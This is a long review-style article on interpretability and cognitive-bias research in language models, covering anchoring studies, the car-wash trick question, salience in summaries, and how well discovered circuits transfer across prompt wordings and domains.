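*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on two kinds of anchor. For 40 factual questions, the anchor was irrelevant, as in the pelican example. For another 60, on facts and real-world decisions, the anchor was part of the conversation. For example, the model first judged whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimated how many it has.

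Eight of the 11 models showed anchoring on a larger share of the questions with related anchors than of those with irrelevant ones. The shares were 37% and 13% for GPT-4o, and 33% and 5% for Qwen3-235B. The two smallest models and Falcon3-7B showed the opposite pattern. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from relevance, because the two sets contain different questions and use different measures. For related anchors, Huang and colleagues divided the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the anchors. For irrelevant ones, they measured how far the answer moved in either direction, so even a move away from the anchor could count as anchoring.

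A cleaner design keeps the question fixed and changes only whether the number is informative. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines an index for this:

$$A = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors have no effect, and 1 means that the estimates move in full proportion to them. Suppose the anchors are 10 and 1,000. If irrelevant anchors lead to estimates of 90 and 110, the index is 0.04. If informative anchors lead to estimates of 50 and 200, it is 0.30. The difference, 0.26, measures how well the model distinguishes evidence from noise. It would be 0 for a model that ignored all numbers or followed them all equally.

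Domain content thus gives the model a possible reason to use the number. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have chosen that figure because it is plausible, so it can be reasonable to move an estimate towards it. The same shift would be unjustified if the number came from a slot machine.

Domain content also brings in knowledge that can compete with the anchor. In earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, models resisted anchors more when they were confident, whether or not they were right. But more information doesn't always protect a model. When Huang and colleagues added helpful background to the prompt, an irrelevant number swayed Llama-3.1-8B on 62% of questions, up from 29%.

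Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, kept the United Nations questions but varied the group of countries and the anchors. Six small models mostly gave higher estimates after a higher anchor. With the original anchors of 10 and 65, the typical difference was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. Each prompt mentioned the anchor twice, first as the result of a spin and then in a question about whether the true percentage was higher or lower. The second mention might look like a hint, so the prompts don't isolate the effect of an irrelevant number.

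The study also calculated how much the anchor contributed to the probability of the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, higher anchors often raised the estimate while lowering this contribution. Both can happen because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%. An anchor that made every answer equally more likely would have a large contribution but no effect on the estimate. To explain anchoring, a measure has to compare answers near the anchor with those further away, as the logit difference does.

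There is little evidence from model internals on questions with domain content. Huang and colleagues applied activation patching to ten questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the anchor mattered mainly in the early layers. Owusu and colleagues also found that the pathways start relatively early in Llama models, but those in Qwen models were concentrated in the middle and late layers, so the location of anchoring differs between models.

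### Conspicuous cues

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The question mentions the distance, which would normally favour walking, but not the overriding need to bring the car.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,145 questions of this type. Each one asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go along with the request. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had the highest pass rate at 54.8%, and eight of the 12 models passed less than 30% of the time. The researchers rewrote and selected questions to make a strong model fail, so these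 rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

Models did worse on questions with more numbers. The numbers may have distracted them, but the questions were different and may also have varied in length and difficulty. A stronger test would add numbers to the same question one at a time.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time even after recognising the trap, but that figure leaves out answers in which the model recognised the trap and refused at once. Including them gives a fairer figure of roughly 60%, since GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied on 44% of all questions and avoided the trap on 27%.

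The researchers then took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem and complied, and asked about the relevant fact without the original task. More than 90% of the answers were now correct, so the models clearly had the knowledge. It is less certain that the numbers had suppressed it, because asking directly also indicates which fact matters.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the cue more carefully by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the distance is short. The score was the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". A model that took account of the requirement should give "drive" the higher probability at every distance to the car wash, so distance should have no effect on the score for the car wash.

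In all seven open models, the preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop. The requirement lowered the whole curve by 2.0 to 10.1 units, depending on the model. In six models this wasn't enough to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving at every distance, but its preference for walking was already weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was +0.9, and the requirement lowered its scores by an average of 2.5. So it gave the right answer even though the irrelevant distance still affected its preference.

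A right answer can also come from a habit of choosing the more cautious option. Li and colleagues checked for this with 100 contrast pairs in which a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", removes the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option almost every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. Across the ten models tested, the rate of unnecessary caution ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with about 10% for human raters. A right answer to the car-wash question alone doesn't show whether a model attended to the requirement or was generally cautious, so the minimal version needs to be paired with one in which walking is right.

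Surrounding text can also change the result. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the bare question in all 20 trials, but answered correctly in 85% of trials when instructed to set out the situation and the task first. In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 was right every time with those instructions alone. When they were embedded in a longer prompt, like those used in applications, it was right in 0% or 30% of trials, depending on the prompt.

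### What models keep in a summary

Salience can also mean importance within a text. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking 13 models to summarise real documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model with less space drops the least important information first. The documents were clinical trial abstracts, sections of research papers on language processing and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts.

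The researchers drew up questions that a summary might answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. They split the full document's answer to each question into separate claims and calculated the share that the summary supported. If the answer contains five claims and the summary supports two, the score is 0.4. If a question's score stays high in very short summaries, its topic is salient to the model.

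In summaries of clinical trial abstracts, the models kept the focus of the study and the medical condition even at 10 words, but mostly left out the study design and statistical significance until the summaries reached 100 words or more. How often the abstracts mentioned a topic didn't explain this order, since only 26% of them mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries tended to include adverse effects when the abstract did.

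A model's priorities were almost identical from one run to the next, with an average correlation of 0.98. When models were asked to rate the importance of each question, however, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what they kept in their summaries. A model's choices are therefore better evidence of what stands out to it than its own ratings. Human experts' ratings matched the summaries even less well (0.24), but the experts also disagreed with one another, and they rated the questions without writing summaries themselves.

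### One process or several?

Summarisation differs from the minimal tasks because it requires selecting what matters. A model that keeps the main result of a trial is doing what the user asked, so it isn't giving that result undue weight. In the minimal tasks, free picking has no wrong answer, and an irrelevant anchor or distance should not influence the response.

The effects also appear to work differently. An anchor of 50 pulls estimates towards 50, whereas a distance of 50 metres favours walking because it implies a short trip. A default choice needs no cue beyond the options themselves. Reasoning may also affect them differently. It didn't improve coordination in GPT-oss, but the two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested had the lowest rates of anchoring. This is weak evidence, because those two models also differ from the others in size and training, and better coordination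 isn't the same as a weaker default.

More capable models tend to do better on both anchoring and the car-wash questions, so scores on the two could be correlated across models even if they don't share a mechanism. A better behavioural test would use one model and keep the number in each prompt the same, but vary how conspicuous it is, for example by moving it to the end. If one process is responsible for both effects, making the number more conspicuous should move estimates closer to the anchor and make the model more likely to recommend walking.

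Transferring a circuit between tasks would give the most direct evidence. A researcher could take the edges that carry an anchor and test whether they also carry the effect of replacing "50" with X's in the car-wash question. A positive result wouldn't be enough, since the edges might carry any number the model reads. Disrupting them would also have to reduce both errors while leaving the model able to use a distance when it matters, as it does for the coffee shop. For default choices, the same disruption should spread the answers more evenly over the five times of the week, and for summaries it should change which topics remain in a 10-word summary. None of these studies ran such a test, so they don't yet show that a circuit for anchoring is a circuit for salience in general.

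## Testing a mechanism on other wordings of the same task

Before testing a circuit on a different task, a researcher can test it on different wordings of the same task. Researchers have done this most often with indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object.

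In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Much of the later work on circuits followed their approach of choosing a narrow task, writing prompts from templates, finding the parts of the model that matter for the task, and describing the algorithm those parts carry out. The algorithm Wang and colleagues described finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

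At the second "John", some attention heads detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes a final group of heads, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers copy the name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried sentences that this algorithm can't solve. Adding "Mary was happy" between the two clauses makes both names appear twice, so discarding repeated names leaves none. Adding "Mary sat on a bench" after that makes Mary the most repeated name.

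GPT-2 small still gave Mary a higher logit than John in both cases, though by a smaller margin. The table shows the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The researchers tested a circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with average values.

| Times the right name appears | Whole model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
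| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With the extra mentions of Mary, the original circuit outperformed the whole model it was meant to explain. This happened because the test replaced everything outside the circuit. The circuit connects the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but it has no such connection for a second "Mary", because the original prompts never contained one. Those heads therefore couldn't detect that Mary was repeated, and the circuit suppressed only John. In the whole model, several of the same heads responded about equally to both names.

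Nainani and colleagues then added ten connections for the second "Mary" and ten more for the third. The extended circuits produced 77% and 79% of the whole model's logit difference. They searched all the model's heads and found none that needed adding. The components therefore still applied to the new prompts, but the three-step description did not. When both names appear twice, the model does better if the right name comes first, and one head attends mainly to whichever name comes first. The rest of how the model chooses remained unexplained.

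The original prompts couldn't reveal this because the right name never appeared twice in them, so "discard repeated names" gave the same answer as other possible rules. The test also shows that a circuit can be unfaithful by scoring higher than the model. On the last prompt, the original circuit's score was 2.6 times the model's, which is as much a mismatch as a score far below the model's.

### Running a circuit on another wording

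A transfer test needs two templates, A and B. The researcher finds a circuit on each, then runs both circuits on new prompts from template B. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the same kind of faithfulness score, $f$, as the study of anchoring pathways. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the model on an altered prompt, and 1 means that it matches the whole model on the original. The shortfall in transfer from A to B is

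$$\Delta_{A \to B} = f(\text{circuit B on prompts B}) - f(\text{circuit A on prompts B})$$

The researcher tests both circuits on the same prompts, so the difficulty of template B can't by itself explain a shortfall. They then repeat the test from B to A, since the result can differ in that direction.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. If circuit A has edges 1 to 5 and circuit B has edges 3 to 7, they share three of seven edges. The index is therefore 3/7, or 0.43, although each circuit contains 60% of the other's edges. In the study of repeated names, the original circuit had 110 edges and the first extension had those plus 10 more, so the index is 110/120, or 0.92.

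An index of 0.43 is well above chance. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of a model's edges in every circuit, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.026. Two circuits found on separate halves of the prompts from a single template had an index of only 0.58, so an index of 0.5 between templates is close to the result of repeating the search on one template.

The index also treats missing and extra parts alike. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, the index is 0.5. The smaller circuit might fail on the larger one's template, even though the larger one could do everything the smaller one does.

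### Where transfer fails

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did poorly. They found each circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, such as active and passive sentences, or two names and three, which gave 136 pairs.

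They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor. To set the floor, they drew two random samples from the same test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor was the difference in scores that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. Its median was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
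|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but the table counts small failures along with large ones. Where the scores hardly varied, neither failure exceeded about 3 points. One of the seven pairs in the last column fell short by 5.9 points in its weaker direction, against a floor of 5.3.

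Other failures were large. Replacing the names with labels, so that "Person X" gives a drink to "Person Y", prevented circuits from transferring in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on the labelled prompts, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on labels. On the prompts with names, the circuit found on labels scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found on names. A researcher who replaced names with labels to remove domain content would be studying partly different connections.

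In the box task, a circuit can fail to transfer even when the wording stays the same. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and then asks what one box contains. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on those same questions. The last-box circuit did transfer to questions about the first box.

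One-way results like this are ambiguous. The circuit that transfers may contain the other mechanism and more, or the two mechanisms may be different but overlap. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ, but it could still be due to chance in the search for the circuit. The noise floor accounts only for chance in the choice of test prompts, because the circuit is held fixed. A second search on the same template might have found a circuit that transfers.

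Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap index was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.54 for those that transferred in both. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an index of 0.35, yet each scored at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. The same model's circuits for names and labels had a slightly higher index, 0.38, but transferred in neither direction.

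Pooling all the wordings before searching for a circuit doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal numbers. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the two separate circuits. A researcher who saw only those two high scores might conclude that one mechanism does both tasks. The same could happen with two wordings of one task, so a high average score over many templates doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

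### Two groups of templates for one rule of grammar

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a sharper division in subject–verb agreement, the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used 15 sentence templates, each in a singular and a plural version, and identified a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

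The templates differ in more than style, which may help explain the division. In "The books that the author", the next verb has to agree with the last word. In "The author from the offices", it has to agree with "author", so the model must carry information about that noun past the plural "offices". A model may therefore need attention heads to move the information in the second case but not in the first, even though people may see one rule of grammar in both.

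Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task has unlimited possible templates. To illustrate the practical risk, they took a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt and patched it into another, where it favoured singular verbs. However, their evidence is mainly overlap, which is weaker than a systematic transfer test.

They also distinguish the effect of rewording from the effect of drawing new prompts from the same template. Some of the variation between samples comes from the way the search scores edges. A widely used method called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps, as the search for anchoring pathways did, and multiplies this average by the total change in an edge's activation $a$. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

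$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{new score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps and $g_k$ is the rate at which the output responds to the activation at step $k$. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps, when the output doesn't respond to it ($g_0 = 0$). In the second step, the output would respond ($g_1 = 1$), but the activation no longer changes. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2, although the rise had no effect, while the new method gives it 0. Across several models and tasks, the new method's circuits were at least as consistent from sample to sample as those of EAP-IG, and often more so, but the differences between templates remained.

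### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, make the strongest case against reading different circuits as different mechanisms. Their task is to continue a repeated sequence. The model sees A B C D, some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should output D. They kept this template fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They drew three samples of prompts per condition and found a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

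Circuits from different bands had different edges, and the difference was statistically reliable. But circuits from the same band differed almost as much. The table leaves out the smallest model, which was poor at the task.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, same band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
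| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, two searches on the same kind of prompt produced circuits with an index of only 0.385, yet the circuits worked almost equally well on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If two routes through the model carry the same signal, a search that removes edges one at a time can remove either route as long as the other remains, and a tiny difference between prompts can determine which one is kept. The searches can therefore produce different circuits that perform the same function.

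Edges that appeared in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. Adding the edges found in just one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band, but also by 73 points on the others, so these edges weren't specialised for that band. Random edges added only 1 point. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

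The researchers also copied the internal state at the end of a prompt from one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a difference in mechanism, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. The tests found different mechanisms in these models.

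The result also depends on how finely the test selects connections. A common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including many connections that the search rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 85 points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The looser test makes an incomplete circuit look nearly complete, and it can hide the fact that different sets of edges perform the same function.

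The size of a circuit depends on how researchers divide the model. The original circuit for indirect objects has 110 edges in the test with repeated names, but a later evaluation that divides the connections differently represents the same circuit with 963. Overlap figures can therefore be compared only if they are based on the same way of dividing the model.

### One mechanism or several?

The frequency experiment never changed the wording, so it doesn't show that different templates share a mechanism. Its largest difference in overlap, 0.032, is tiny compared with the split between the two groups of agreement templates, which had almost no overlap with each other. Redundancy could explain that split only if the model had two equivalent routes and the search consistently found a different one for each group. A transfer test between the groups would settle whether redundancy was the cause.

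The pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are harder to explain as interchangeable circuits, because interchangeable circuits should work on each other's prompts. The 86 one-way pairs are more ambiguous. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on common words reached 72% accuracy on rarer ones, while circuits found on rarer words reached 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. This can't explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues, who gave every circuit in a model the same number of edges. But a fixed limit may leave out edges that only the harder wording needs.

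The number of mechanisms a researcher counts sometimes depends on the similarity threshold they choose. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. Sun ranked the edges of Gemma 2 2B by importance for each group, then placed groups in the same family if their rankings were correlated above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 gave one family, while 0.6 gave about five.

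Neither answer is wrong, because the problems share important components but differ in how much they rely on other components. But the finer division also matches a difference in behaviour. It separates problems whose first number is longer from those whose second number is longer, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 points. There is more reason to take a division in the circuits seriously when it predicts a difference in behaviour that the researcher didn't use to find it.

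### Do discovery methods find the right circuit?

Transfer tests assume that the search found a good circuit for each template. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four discovery methods on four tasks with published circuits and on ten small models with known mechanisms. They ran each method 30 times per task on different samples of prompts, and made every circuit the same size as the reference circuit. They measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on new prompts.

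For indirect objects, the published circuit agreed with the model 99% of the time. The four methods averaged between 86% and 98%, and each produced 30 different circuits in 30 runs on a single template. On a task of completing Python documentation, the published circuit agreed only 34% of the time, and three of the methods did slightly better. On one model with a known mechanism, one method averaged 26% while two others averaged almost 100%. Agreement doesn't prove that a method recovered the reference edges, since different circuits can give the same answers, but such low agreement shows that a method missed something important.

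The worse circuit also sometimes gets the better faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. On the four tasks with published circuits, the circuit that agreed less often with the model got the better standard score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of 1 to 2 points.

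The explanation resembles what happened with the second "Mary". Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and this disrupts some circuits more than others. When the researchers restored some of the model's original signals, the better circuit then got the better score in 96 of 100 cases. They had searched for restorations with this effect, but confirmed each one on new prompts. A transfer failure might therefore reflect the replacement values rather than the wording, so a researcher should repeat the test with another kind of replacement.

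### A procedure for testing a new wording

The first step is to check that the behaviour still occurs with the new wording. The model still chose 17 on only one of Huang and Liu's twelve new number requests. If the answer changes, the researcher can't test whether the same mechanism produces it, but can still measure a preference that exists in both wordings, such as the logit difference between 17 and 15.

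None of these studies establishes how many templates are enough. A reasonable plan is to search for circuits on about six templates that each differ from a starting template in one respect, and to hold out at least ten others. The researcher should hold out whole templates, because new names in a familiar sentence don't test a new wording. Some held-out templates should change several things at once, and some should make the proposed algorithm fail, as the repeated names did. The researcher should set the circuit size, scoring method and threshold for failure before running the held-out templates.

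The number held out limits the claim. If a circuit transfers to all $n$ held-out templates, the failure rate among templates in general could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 26% for ten templates and about 10% for thirty. The formula assumes the researcher drew the templates at random from those the claim covers. Templates that one person writes in one sitting are probably more alike than a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

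The researcher needs at least three searches per template, each on a fresh sample of prompts, to tell a changed mechanism from an unstable search. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that detecting the small differences in overlap between their frequency bands takes two to five searches. The researcher then tests transfer between circuits from the same template and between circuits from different templates.

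| Transfer within a template | Transfer between templates | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works both ways | One mechanism, even if the edges differ |
| Works | Works one way | One circuit contains more of what both templates need, or the mechanisms partly overlap |
| Works | Fails both ways | Different mechanisms |
| Fails | Any result | Unstable search, so no conclusion about the wording |

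Overlap between templates likewise needs to be compared with overlap within a template. If three circuits from template A have an average overlap index of 0.40 with one another and 0.38 with circuits from template B, the new wording has made little difference. If the figures are 0.70 and 0.05, the new wording has probably changed the connections that the model relies on, and a transfer test can show whether the change matters.

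When transfer fails, the researcher can keep only the edges that appear in most of the searches on a template and test again. In the frequency experiment, this raised accuracy by about 5 points. The researcher can also try a larger circuit. If the shortfall disappears when the circuit grows from 5% to 10% of the edges, the first circuit may just have been incomplete. If the failure persists, the researcher can copy internal states between matched prompts from the two templates, for example to see whether a state that leads to "Mary" in an active sentence also leads to "Mary" in a passive one. If it does, later parts of the model can use that state in both sentences, even if the two circuits share few edges.

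## Testing a mechanism on ordinary text and real subject matter

A circuit can work on every wording of a minimal prompt and still do little in ordinary use, where the model also uses learned information about the subject. To test for this, a researcher can put domain content back into the prompt or find ordinary text in which the process should occur, then repeat the original intervention and check whether it has the same effect.

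Researchers can add subject matter back to a minimal prompt in steps. Huang and Liu zeroed neuron 8172 in Qwen3-4B, which made the model answer "17" more often when the range was 1 to 40. A researcher could zero the same neuron while the model answers "Give me a percentage between 1% and 40%", and again while it chooses a discount for a late parcel in the same range. If the edit worked on the percentage but not on the discount, the business setting would be the likely reason. Ordinary text is closer to what the model processes in use, but it rarely comes in contrast pairs, and the researcher has to decide where in a passage the process should occur.

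Both tests need a matched control, because damaging almost any part of a model can make it perform worse. For attention heads, the usual control is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. For example, if a researcher found four heads that seem to matter for completing a sentence correctly, the control would be to remove four random heads from the same layers.

| Prompts | Accuracy, untouched | Four chosen heads removed | Four random heads removed | Effect specific to the chosen heads |
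|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 60% | 20% | 57% | 37 points |
| Ordinary | 60% | 45% | 47% | 2 points |

On ordinary prompts, removing the chosen heads lowers performance by 15 points, but removing random heads lowers it by 13. The chosen heads therefore hardly matter there, and the 15-point drop is little evidence of partial transfer.

### A stated falsehood against a remembered fact

Researchers have re-examined in unusual detail one such finding, about what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, each on 10,000 prompts with the same structure as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training.

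GPT-2 small favoured the true word over the false one in only 4% of cases, and Pythia did so in 30%. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads in the last two layers did the most to shift the prediction towards the true word. Both attended mainly to the false word, "Google", and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of the true word, "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five. This changed only 2 of the model's 33,264 attention values, but the fact now won in 50% of cases. Changing three values in Pythia also raised the fact's share to 50%.

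A head's attention weights add up to 1, so multiplying any weight above 0.2 by five gives a value that no real prompt could produce. The edit is therefore better evidence that the heads can control the answer than of what they normally do. Removing the two heads is a fairer test of their normal role, and it cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The heads do contribute to factual answers on these prompts, but the model seldom gives one even with both heads intact.

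### New wordings, models and subjects

In 2025, two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the study and reproduced most of its results. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, then changed the wording, the model and the subject matter. One change replaced the second sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the fact rather than the falsehood, excluding all other answers.

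| Prompt | Untouched | Attention in the two heads multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", sentence to complete | 5% | 46% |
| "Review", sentence to complete | 2% | 31% |
| "Validate", sentence to complete | 6% | 50% |
| "Redefine", question to answer | 50% | 94% |

Rephrasing the prompt as a question raised the share of factual answers about as much as editing the heads did. In the original format, the model can complete the second sentence by repeating the first, and the question breaks that pattern without changing the facts stored in the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the question version used a smaller set of prompts. The 94% also leaves out more than 1,300 answers that were neither the fact nor the falsehood, and including them lowers the fact's share to about 64%.

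The edit did much less in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Switching off the head that most favoured the falsehood, or boosting the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether the mechanism is spread over more heads in Llama or their method for finding heads is unreliable in this model.

Subject matter made a large difference too. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about cars, computers or electronics, mostly about which company makes a product. The product's name often included the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". After the edit, the fact became the more common answer in these categories and in one for the internet and telecoms, but the falsehood remained more common in all the others.

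Part of that gap may arise because the model didn't know some of the facts. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model knew, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small answered just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly when the false sentence was absent. They used the unfiltered set to compare subjects. Suppressing a falsehood can't make the model recall a fact it never learned, so the heads may work the same way across subjects and still produce fewer right answers in some.

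### From recalling facts to suppressing copies

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, the second team (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what the heads do. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer. The team multiplied the attention by ten, which worked slightly better than five. GPT-2 small then gave the fact 71% of the time when the name contained it and 23% of the time when it didn't. When the name didn't contain the fact, 45% of the answers were neither the fact nor the falsehood.

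Much of what looked like recall was therefore probably copying from the product's name. After the edit suppressed the false company, the model could still copy "Honda" from "Honda Aviator". Pythia seems to have recalled more, since the edit still raised its share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40% when the name didn't contain the answer.

Campregher and colleagues then replaced the falsehood with the truth, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Right answers fell steadily as the boost to the heads increased, which should not happen if the heads suppress only words that contradict what the model learned in training. With attention multiplied by ten, both models were right less than 70% of the time, and Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads seem to suppress copying in general, as earlier work on one of them had suggested.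 On the original prompts, every word the model might copy from that position was false, so suppressing copying had the same effect as suppressing falsehoods.

Although the original description of the heads' effect was wrong, boosting the heads still worked well on new sentence structures, such as prompts beginning "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." Across nine combinations of first and second sentence, the unedited model gave the fact on between 0.1% and 22% of the prompts, and the best boost tested raised this to between 33% and 77%. Boosting random heads in the same layers had little effect at moderate strength.

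Averages over all subjects can also hide a mechanism. In Pythia, two heads favoured the falsehood for some kinds of answer, such as locations, languages or organisations, and the fact for others. Their average effects were close to zero, so a search over the pooled prompts would have missed them.

### Does it matter who says so?

The false statements in these prompts come with no indication of whether they are reliable. In ordinary use, a claim may come from an expert or from a rumour. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) varies how reliable a claim appears while keeping the claim the same. In one prompt, the grass is "definitely purple", and in the other, there is an unverified rumour that it is purple. The model then has to give the colour of the grass in both cases.

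They first found a direction in the model's activations that separates confident claims from rumours, using prompts in which the claim was true. They then turned to false claims and exchanged the values along this direction between the two prompts of each pair, at eight layers. Like Che and Li's swaps for known and unknown names, this tests natural values. The measure is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

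Here $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of confident and rumour prompts on which the model follows the false claim, and the arrows mark the shares after a swap. Suppose the model follows 90% of confident claims and 10% of rumours. If the swaps lower the first share to 66% and raise the second to 40%, the gap closure is (30 + 24)/80, or about 0.68.

The score was 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 for OLMo-2-7B. The measure adds two swaps, so a direction that carried the whole effect would score 2. In Qwen, each swap reproduced only about a third of the natural difference on average. The control directions had almost no effect in Qwen, but in Llama and OLMo the strongest control in one set had between a third and a half of the real direction's effect.

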